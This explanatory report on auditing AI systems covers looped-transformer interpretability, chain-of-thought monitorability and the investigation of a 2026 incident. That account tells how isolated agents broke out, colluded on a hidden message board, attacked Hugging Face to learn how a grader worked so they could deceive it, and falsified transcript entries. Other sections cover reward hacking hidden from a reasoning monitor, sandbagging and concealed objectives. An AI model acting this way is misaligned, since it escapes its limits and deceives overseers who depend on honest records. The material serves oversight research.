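In the experiment with two intermediate values, both were clear even when the CODI model got the final answer wrong. The model may have completed the first two steps and failed at the last, similar to how DeepSeek V3 seems to have recalled two atomic numbers but failed to add them.

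### Running the same layers again

Looped models keep more of the ordinary design. They still produce a token at each position, but only after applying some or all of their layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares two looped models with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model.

Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, runs each token through its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer applications. Its developers trained the output layer to predict the next token at the end of every loop. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, applies two layers once, repeats a core of four layers, and finishes with two more. Wang and Reid used 16 repeats, or 68 layer applications. At each repeat, the core receives its own previous output and the question as processed by the first two layers. Huginn's developers trained only its final prediction, but they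 varied the number of repeats during training.

Standard recording software stores one activation per layer and position, so each loop through the same layers overwrites the activations saved from the previous one. The auditor is left with activations from only the last loop and gets no error message. Wang and Reid avoided this by treating every application of a layer as a separate layer.

The Jacobian lens, which relies on an activation's average effect on a later one, also needed adapting. When Wang and Reid fitted it to Ouro's final output, the first three loops seemed to contain only punctuation. They then fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop and found meaningful words from the second loop onwards, or earlier for easy questions.

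### Ouro builds the concept again

Three prompts show how Ouro's readings develop.

| Prompt | What Wang and Reid could read |
|---|---|
| The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands | "Paris" ranks first at the end of loop 1 and of every later loop |
| The currency of the country shaped like a boot | Loop 1 shows only words such as "boots" and "shoe"; loop 2 shows "Italy", which remains in loops 3 and 4 |
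| 47 + 38 | "Eighty" appears at the end of loop 2; the full answer settles in the middle layers only in loop 4 |

In the boot riddle, "Italy" is an intermediate value that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Wang and Reid argue that Ouro destroys it at the end of each loop and derives it again in the next, although it seems to survive from loop 2 to loop 4. They took activations from the middle of loop 2 and used the average Jacobian to carry them forward to the middle of loop 3. The model's own activations contained "Italy" at both points, but the forwarded vector was only about a tenth as strong in the "Italy" direction as loop 3's own activation, and the method no longer distinguished "Italy" from an unrelated concept. The vector kept between 27% and 46% of its overall size. In Qwen, the same method carried "Italy" across 39 layers.

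Their explanation is that Ouro's training requires the output layer to read the activation at the end of each loop, so the model converts its conclusions into a form close to tokens, and the next loop converts them back. "Destroys" is therefore slightly misleading. The representation from the middle of the loop disappears, but some of its information may carry over to the next loop in another form that an average linear map can't capture.

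Interventions support this reading. When Wang and Reid removed the direction for a single concept in loop 2, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct. When they removed the ten directions that best accounted for each activation, only 6 stayed correct, while removing ten random directions did little damage. So later loops can repair a small loss, but they don't simply start again from the question.

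Wang and Reid also swapped one concept for another in the middle of a run and checked whether the answer changed to match. Swapping in loops 2, 3 and 4 together worked in 38% of trials, close to the 42% for Qwen. Swapping only in loop 2 worked in 21%. When this failed, the new answer typically rose to rank 7 by the end of loop 2, then fell to 44 by the end of loop 4 as the original returned to first place. Swapping only in loop 4 worked in 25% of trials, apparently because the original answer was already too well established. An auditor who swaps a concept in only one loop and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that concept.

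### Huginn reads the question again

In Huginn, a concept stays readable once it has appeared. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" ranked first in the second and third repeats and again at several points up to the fifteenth. Each lens worked only for the one or two repeats before its target point, so Wang and Reid needed several lenses to cover the whole run.

Huginn still needs the question in its later repeats to produce "Tokyo", rather than computing the answer early and storing it. Wang and Reid tested this by no longer feeding the question back in from the eighth repeat onwards. The answer's median rank, which had been 11, dropped to 2,749 at the first repeat after the cut and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. Even reducing the input to a quarter of its strength for only the last four repeats changed the next token for all eight prompts.

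The researchers then replaced the incoming question with another that differed by one word. Huginn switched to the new question's answer in all 30 trials, even when the replacement began at the twelfth repeat. The old answer faded within about two repeats, and the new one came close to first place within about four. Huginn therefore keeps recomputing the concept from the question and retains little of what it computed before.

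This means an auditor's early reading can be accurate and still have almost no bearing on the output. When Wang and Reid removed ten directions from the activations in the last stretch of repeats, all 28 previously correct answers became wrong. When they removed the directions only in the stretch before that, 27 of the 28 stayed correct. The final answer depends on the question and the last few repeats, and much of the run before them seems replaceable.

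The comparison can't show which design is easier to audit because Ouro and Huginn differ in how often their developers trained the output layer, whether the question enters again, and the rest of their training. Wang and Reid note that they can't attribute Huginn's stable readings to the repeated input alone. Doing so would require matched models trained with and without repeated input.

### Does a looped model have readable steps?

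A concept can stay readable without being part of a chain of steps. In the sushi example, "Tokyo" is the answer, and "Japan" would be the intermediate value. In 2025, Lu and colleagues looked for a chain in Huginn with two readouts, the logit lens and a "coda lens", which applies the model's closing layers before the output layer. As Wang and Reid report, the two readouts gave systematically different results across the four core layers, and Lu and colleagues found little evidence of an interpretable latent chain of thought. This is compatible with the later results, which show that Huginn's activations contain readable concepts but include few examples of one step leading to the next.

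The best example of a readable difference in reasoning is a question about which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. Wang and Reid counted the layers and positions at which each word was prominent. In Ouro, "Euro" peaked at 259 in loop 2 and then fell to 188, while "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the four loops. Huginn answered "Euro", and words for Italy or the lira were prominent at only five places in its run. The readings suggest that Ouro considered a plausible wrong answer and moved away from it, whereas Huginn never identified the country. This is only one prompt, and the counts alone don't prove that either word influenced the answer.

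Looping can also destroy correct work. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which noisy updates overwrite correct deductions and even undo finished solutions. An auditor who sees only the final loop could conclude that the model never found the answer. The paper's remedy, InfiLoop, keeps a running summary of past loops and learns how much of each new update to accept. A small model with InfiLoop solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. The summary stays the same size however long the model runs, so it doesn't give the auditor a separate copy of each loop.

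Serving software normally discards the outputs of earlier loops as well. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reports that each loop yields its own usable prediction of the next token. Comparing the last prediction with an earlier one raised the score of Ouro's reasoning version on a mathematics competition from 61.9% to 73.3%, so the discarded predictions contain useful information. A developer who wanted a compact record of an Ouro run could save the activation at the end of each loop. With these four vectors per token, an auditor could see when the prediction stopped changing, but not how the model computed it.

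An auditor can still replay a looped model's run in full because the model still writes tokens. But the auditor has to know how many loops the model ran, since a replay with a different number could produce a different answer. Ouro, for example, has a trained component that can stop the loops early.

### The dispute over Astra

These designs attracted wider attention in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in its forthcoming Astra model. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) traces the claim to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.

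Safety researchers were alarmed. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler thought the company might be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the step "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out what happened in July, when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI's example and taking it further.

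Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 applied 100 layers to each token, Astra would apply at most 200 before producing a token, so it would still need to write out long reasoning. Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used recurrence, and he promised more details of the architecture later. He also expected written reasoning to become harder to monitor for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report architectural changes of this kind.

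The design partly supports the reply. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that the recurrence runs through the layers at one token and passes no extra hidden state to the next token. This limits the number of hidden steps per token, whereas a model like Coconut can in principle continue from vector to vector for as long as its developer allows. Adding layers to an ordinary model would give it the same ability to reason without writing.

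The critics' concern about precedent is harder to answer. Adding layers makes a model slower and more expensive to train, while looping adds depth without adding parameters. With a design like Huginn's, a developer can also raise the number of repeats after training. Pachocki's ratio applies to one model, and the next could be deeper.

OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a chapter on monitorability that includes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. On 10 November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote. It found that some changes in architecture, and better prediction of text during initial training, improve how well a model reasons without a chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they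 become more capable. This conclusion agrees with Pachocki's prediction, but the findings also confirm that architecture can contribute to the problem.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Five days later, it published measurements of how well its base models predict text. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped, citing The Information.

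Besides the total depth, an auditor of a looped Astra would need to know which layers repeat, whether the question enters again, and whether the developers trained the output layer on every loop. In Ouro and Huginn, the right places to read and patch depend on these three details.

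## Do written reasoning logs record how the conclusion was reached?

An auditor with a model's chain of thought can read it without a lens, a probe or access to the weights. Suppose a model writes "Tungsten is 74 and carbon is 6, so the sum is 80" before answering the tungsten question. Whether this sentence records how the model reached 80 depends on what the auditor expects of it.

A log is complete if it contains everything that contributed to the answer. This log is incomplete because it leaves out how the model recalled the 74. A log is faithful if the steps it states caused the answer. If the model recalled the total from memory and then wrote a sum to match, the log is unfaithful, even though the arithmetic is correct. The auditor can test for this by changing 74 to 73 in the log and letting the model continue. If the model writes 79, its answer depends on the written number. If it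 still writes 80, the answer may have come from elsewhere, or the model may have noticed the mistake.

A reasoning log can mislead by omission even if every reason it lists affected the conclusion. For example, a model might reject a loan application because of the applicant's income, debts and postcode, but produce a log that lists only the income and debts.

A log can help catch misconduct even if it is neither complete nor faithful. If a coding agent writes that it will edit the tests because it can't pass them, a monitor can check the test files. This warning is useful even if the agent would have edited the tests without writing it.

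### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

Korbak and colleagues point out that a standard transformer can't carry out a long chain of dependent steps without writing some of them down. For example, an agent planning a break-in with forty dependent steps has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) distinguishes text that rationalises a conclusion from text that does part of the computation. Earlier studies had found models using a hint without mentioning it, but a model can use a simple hint without writing out any reasoning. When Emmons and colleagues made the misconduct harder, the models exposed their reasoning. Models could learn to hide their intentions from a monitor, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

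The argument covers only steps that a model can't do silently. Planning the break-in may take many steps, but deciding to attempt it may take a single pass, so the model may not need to write down its reasons. More capable models can also do more without writing. Even text that a model needs can be uninformative. The filler dots in the experiments by Brauer and colleagues improved the models' accuracy, but a reader would have learned nothing from them.

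### Decisions before the first word

A model may not need to write out its reasoning to choose between two actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether models decide to use a tool, such as a search engine, before they start to reason about it. They trained linear probes on activations from two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, taken just before the first word of reasoning.

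Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored over 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and over 0.90 in the fourth. The score dipped early in the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time.

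A choice can be predictable before the model has made it. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, anyone who reads the request can guess that the model won't call the tool. The probe may have detected how well the tools suited the request.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers subtracted the average activation before "no tool" decisions from the average before "tool" decisions. They then added the resulting vector v to the model's activations:

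h′ = h + αv

Steering with a positive α pushes a model towards a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away from one. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned before deciding. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark". Qwen normally replied that it could only adjust the volume. With the vector added, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 because the volume control was the available tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models compare the original and altered responses, and report that the reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. The log is clearly unfaithful in such cases, because the researchers know that the vector changed the decision and the text contains no sign of it.

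The experiment is weaker evidence that the models had decided before they began to write. The researchers kept adding the vector while the model produced its reasoning, so the vector could have influenced the decision at any point. The reasoning also seems to have affected the decision. On one benchmark, the vector induced a tool call in 62% of Qwen's cases with reasoning and only 29% without. This may be partly because a longer response gives the vector more tokens to act on, but reasoning that only justified a decision already made should have made little difference.

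### Sums worked out on the page

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for arithmetic with several dependent steps. The study tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". After three worked examples, the models wrote out the steps as B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6.

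The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable, layer and token position, using 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no equations with the first set. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe could read B in about half of the problems and A in 18%. While the model was writing, the figures rose to at least 97%. All nine models followed this pattern. When a problem included a third variable that the answer didn't require, the probes read its value in at most 44% of cases.

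Kudo and colleagues then copied activations from one problem into another. Once the model had written its steps, changing the activations at those steps could change the final answer, but changing those at the original question could not. Each step depended on the one before it, and the answer depended mostly on the last few, so the written steps were faithful for these problems.

This fits the argument that a model's reasoning on hard tasks shows up in its log. A model may decide whether to call a tool in a single judgement, but to find A in a chain of equations it must first find B. An auditor therefore has better grounds to trust a log of a long calculation than a log of the reasons for a choice. However, the worked examples showed the models exactly which steps to write, and larger models may not need to write them. DeepSeek V3 solved some of its chains of equations without writing any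 steps.

When the smallest model, Llama3.2-3B, wrote a wrong value for B, the probes had often read the correct value at an earlier token. The log contains the mistake and the steps that followed from it, but no sign of the earlier correct value.

### What a failed chain leaves behind

If a model's activations can hold correct values when its written reasoning is wrong, they might also hold the correct answer before the model writes any reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) examined this using 1,319 school-level maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of them when it reasoned in writing and 8.7% when told to give only the answer. The researchers then patched activations from the written reasoning, one at a time, into the answer-only run.

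For 99.5% of the problems, at least one of these patches produced the right answer. The written reasoning had failed on about 200 problems, and for all but six of those, at least one patch worked.

One successful patch on a problem means little, because the researchers made around 3,000 attempts per problem. A typical solution had about 180 tokens, and they patched about half of the layers. When they replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those patches still produced the right answer.

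Many patches also made the model show its working despite the instruction not to. It was right 62.5% of the time when it showed full working, compared with 10.8% when it gave only an answer. Activations from the first quarter of the original reasoning worked best, although most of the calculation was still to come. These results suggest that many patches prompted the model to solve the problem afresh rather than supplying a finished solution. Mehrafarin and colleagues interpret the results more strongly, as evidence that the activations encode enough information to solve the task.

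Their clearest evidence that the failed chains differ is that successful patches tended to be less common in them. In a random pair of one correct and one failed chain, the correct chain has the higher share of successful patches 82% of the time. Useful information seems to appear and disappear in a failed chain without ever controlling the answer.

In a follow-up in November, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, two of the researchers extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the activations that led to the right answer (c⁺) and those that didn't (c⁻), and computed a direction:

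d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They then turned the last activation of the answer-only prompt to point in this direction. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it reasoned in writing, and it used only about 19 tokens per question.

But the researchers used the correct answers to sort the activations. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", the sorting picks out activations that make the model output "yes", whether or not the model could have worked that out. When the researchers tried to predict the direction from the question alone, accuracy was no better than with the answer-only prompt. Averaging the directions for all the questions in a task didn't help either. So an auditor who doesn't already know the right answer can't use the method to find out what a failed chain left out.

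### A penalty that silenced the log

Training can make a log less informative even if the model's behaviour gets no better. Models in training sometimes engage in reward hacking, earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that hard-codes the outputs the tests expect. A developer can penalise this, but if the penalty also depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid it either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

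This happened by accident in a small training run at Google that was not part of any released model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

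These figures imply that a monitor relying on the written reasoning could record a fall in shortcuts when the number had risen. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, it would take 126 at the end and mention 80. The monitor would count about 10% fewer shortcuts, while the number of unmentioned ones had risen from 11 to 46.

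In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, though the evidence comes from one small run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

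An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before relying on its log. It also helps to know how far the model can control what it writes. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. The benchmark didn't exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew this at the time. If a model can shape its text on request, an auditor has one less reason to think that it couldn't hide something, though this doesn't mean that it does.

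### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The largest public test of written logs as evidence followed an attack in July 2026. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

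They had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, each containing one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. They also had a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, with over 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators could reconstruct the attack in detail from these records. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators could identify the agent that founded the board and those that handed out work, and trace how the agents shared their discoveries.

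The transcripts also revealed a motive that the investigators could hardly have worked out from the break-in itself. Many agents had a task that was impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat and soon found a way to produce the answers the test required. But they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

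OpenAI's technical report explains the attack a little differently, describing agents that inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR gives less weight to the search for solutions because many agents were already confident that their task had none. If the agents wanted solutions, developers should protect the answers, but that would not have been enough if the agents wanted to deceive a grader.

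Agents were also candid in their written reasoning in other ways. They acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. They planned openly to deceive the grader but showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read those too. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it raises is that the agents had no reason to learn to guard their chains of thought because OpenAI tries not to train on them. If so, the opposite happened in Google's accidental run.

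The investigators checked the two records against each other by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

### What the transcripts couldn't settle

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and told them that its own researchers had no access either. So nobody could replay a run, or change an agent's belief about the grader and see whether the agent still joined the attack. The log was very useful for understanding misconduct, and the reasons the agents gave in it fit what they did. But the investigators couldn't test whether those reasons caused the agents' actions, so that remains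 an assumption.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some broke off early. METR can't tell how many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, would have tried to cheat in the end, because they all stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for unknown reasons. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although METR found only small and obvious cases.

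The three investigators couldn't read over a thousand transcripts of this length in six days, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct seem more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators on purpose.

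The people reading the transcripts made mistakes too. They first thought that "PHASEONE", a term that came up often on the board, was a stage of a project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit, when OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. Some of the reasoning was so terse that they marked phrases in their paraphrases as uncertain. Readers of the published report can check even less, because OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought.

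A log also can't help stop an attack unless someone reads it in time. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on duty advised that the run did not need to stop. Leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the board's significance, and OpenAI detected the activity behind the attack only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. The company now plans to monitor chains of thought more widely.

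### When agents discard their own reasoning

Some gaps in a log are deliberate. An agent that works on a task for hours builds up a long history, which makes every further step take more compute, so developers look for parts to remove. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that keeps all of an agent's actions and tool outputs but deletes most of the reasoning behind them.

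After each step, the method divides the new reasoning into blocks, usually paragraphs. A second language model then measures how predictable each block is by computing an entropy for every token:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the second model gave to v as the next token. If it gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gave them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. The method averages the entropy over each block, then replaces the most predictable 80% of blocks with a marker for skipped text. If a step has ten blocks of reasoning, the agent keeps two.

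On 260 tasks in coding, office work, security and web use, the agent's average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, while the amount of text the model had to read fell by about a quarter. But predictability is a poor guide to what matters to an auditor. If an agent has written several paragraphs about problems with a failing test, its decision to delete the test may be easy to predict, but an investigator needs the sentence that records it.

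Wang and colleagues found that an agent needed its reasoning less once it had saved the result elsewhere, such as in a file or in code. The agent later had to derive something again, reason further or change its plan in 67.3% of cases when a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, compared with 36.2% when it was also stored elsewhere.

A written record may contain enough for an agent to continue its work but not enough for an auditor to tell how the agent reached its conclusion. Suppose an agent adds the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), writes 80 into a spreadsheet and loses the reasoning. It can continue its work because it needs only the 80. But the spreadsheet doesn't contain the 74 or the 6, and would look the same if the agent had guessed. If someone later asks how it got the number, the agent has to reconstruct an explanation from the spreadsheet and the original question,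 as an outsider would.

Deleting reasoning also changes what the agent does next. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, small deletions sometimes led to much larger changes in the total amount of text, because the agent chose different actions. Removing all the reasoning did not always give the shortest run.

A developer can keep the full record by archiving the reasoning before shortening the agent's working copy. To replay the run, an auditor also needs a list of what was removed from that copy at each step, just as they need a list of dropped cache entries.

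## Which audits need process logs, and which need only outcomes?

Whether an auditor needs a record of a run depends on what the audit has to certify. An outcome audit certifies a claim about what a system produces, so the auditor needs only inputs and outputs. A process audit certifies a claim about how the system produced it, which takes evidence from the run, such as tool calls, a chain of thought, saved activations or a replay. For example, an auditor needs only a periodic table to certify that 80 is the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, but has to examine the run to certify that the model got 80 by adding 74 and 6.

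### Results that anyone can check

If a model's answer is that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the auditor can check it by multiplying the two numbers. The factors are correct even if the model guessed them. Similarly, the auditor doesn't need to know how a model found a mathematical proof if the proof is written for Lean, a program that checks every step. The auditor still has to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

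Such a check certifies one result, not the model. A coding agent might pass every test by copying the fix from the project's version history. The fix works, but the auditor can't conclude that the agent could repair a bug nobody has fixed before.

Statistical claims also need only outcomes. Suppose a lender's model approved 1,000 loans in each of two groups, and 80 borrowers defaulted in one group and 50 in the other. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of

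√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points, which is good evidence that the default rates differ. Activations would add nothing to that evidence. However, the auditor can't measure wrongful rejections this way, because the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The result also holds only for applicants like those in the sample.

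### Two loan models that agree on every test

Suppose Model A approves anyone who earns at least €30,000 a year, and Model B approves anyone who lives in Hillside, a wealthy district. An auditor tests both on 1,000 past applications. Every applicant from Hillside earned more than €30,000, and every applicant from Riverside, the only other district, earned less. The models agree on all 1,000 applications, so they also have the same approval rates for every ethnic group. The auditor can't tell from these results which model uses the address.

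The models disagree only about people whose income doesn't fit their district:

| Income | District | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| €45,000 | Hillside | Approves | Approves |
| €22,000 | Riverside | Rejects | Rejects |
| €45,000 | Riverside | Approves | Rejects |
| €22,000 | Hillside | Rejects | Approves |

If such people make up a share p of all applicants, the chance that n random applications include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this chance is 37% with 1,000 applications and 5% with 3,000. More random testing helps only if the applications resemble those the model will judge in future. If the lender had advertised only to high earners in Hillside and low earners in Riverside, its records might contain no such people.

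A deliberate test is much more efficient. The auditor takes an application from someone in Riverside who earns €22,000, changes the district to Hillside and runs both models again. Model B now approves the loan and Model A still rejects it.

But the auditor has to think of changing the district. The model might rely on something less obvious, such as the applicant's email provider, or it might use the district only for self-employed people under 25. If an application has 30 yes-or-no fields, changing each one in turn takes 30 extra tests, while trying every combination takes more than a billion (2³⁰).

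Evidence about the process can narrow the search. If Model B is a short rule, the auditor can read it and settle the question for every applicant. If it is a language model, patching can show whether the district affects the decision, but editing the application can show this too and doesn't require the weights. Access to the activations is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to edit, or when the deciding factor isn't a field in the application. For example, the model might infer the applicant's ethnicity from several fields.

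### What outcomes leave open

The difference between the two loan models matters legally if the law forbids lenders to use an address as a stand-in for ethnicity. Model B would then rely on a prohibited ground even for applicants whom Model A would also have rejected. To establish this, the auditor has to find out what the decisions depended on, because comparing the decisions themselves can't show it.

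Motives can also matter when auditors already know the outcome, because the right remedy may depend on those motives, as it did after the Hugging Face attack.

An outcome audit is also weak evidence about conditions that nobody tested. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there may not carry over to real use. Verbalizers have indicated that Claude recognised tests even when its text gave no sign of it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the finished model comes too late for some risks. Companies use models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could try to corrupt the training of its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how its staff respond to warnings, which an evaluator can't learn by testing the model.

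Negligence concerns people's conduct, so most of the evidence is outside the model. An auditor needs to know what the developer tested, what warnings its staff received and what they did about them, and even a full trace of every forward pass would contain none of this.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They look for an incident's causes in the system's design and training, the circumstances in which it ran, and the agent's own errors in observation, understanding or decisions. To test these possible causes, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools.

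An ordinary log is often enough to explain what a model did. For example, a customer-support agent might usually look up a person's past orders before giving advice, but give generic advice when a limit on database requests blocks the lookup. Someone who sees only the advice might blame the model, while a record of the failed request reveals the cause. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. An investigator could find such a change by comparing saved versions of the prompt, without examining activations.

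### What METR wants investigators to have

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate misbehaving agents (METR, *Updates*). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions.

One group of questions concerns what happened. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They should also find out whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. The other group concerns the causes. Investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its origin.

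For this work, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training
- ideally, have parts of the training data removed to measure their effect on the model

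This list omits saved activations, but investigators can regenerate them through a replay. A replay also lets investigators change one circumstance at a time, which is the only direct way to find out what an agent would have done if that circumstance had been different. METR's investigators did not have this option when they later examined the Hugging Face attack.

METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and METR proposes full investigations only for the most serious incidents.

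### Does deeper access find more?

Researchers compare auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such auditing games from 2025. In the first, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal that objective, and three of four teams discovered the objective. In the second, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

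People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They taught each version its behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained it, by a weaker or a stronger method, not to admit the behaviour.

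The agent could chat with the model in every setup, and in most it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with another AI writing the inputs | 58.0% |
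| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Adding a vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't need activations or weights, but they need more control than an ordinary chat service offers. Without the second AI to write varied inputs, they did no better than chat alone.

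White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With models that had the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. No tool of any kind did much better than chat with models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

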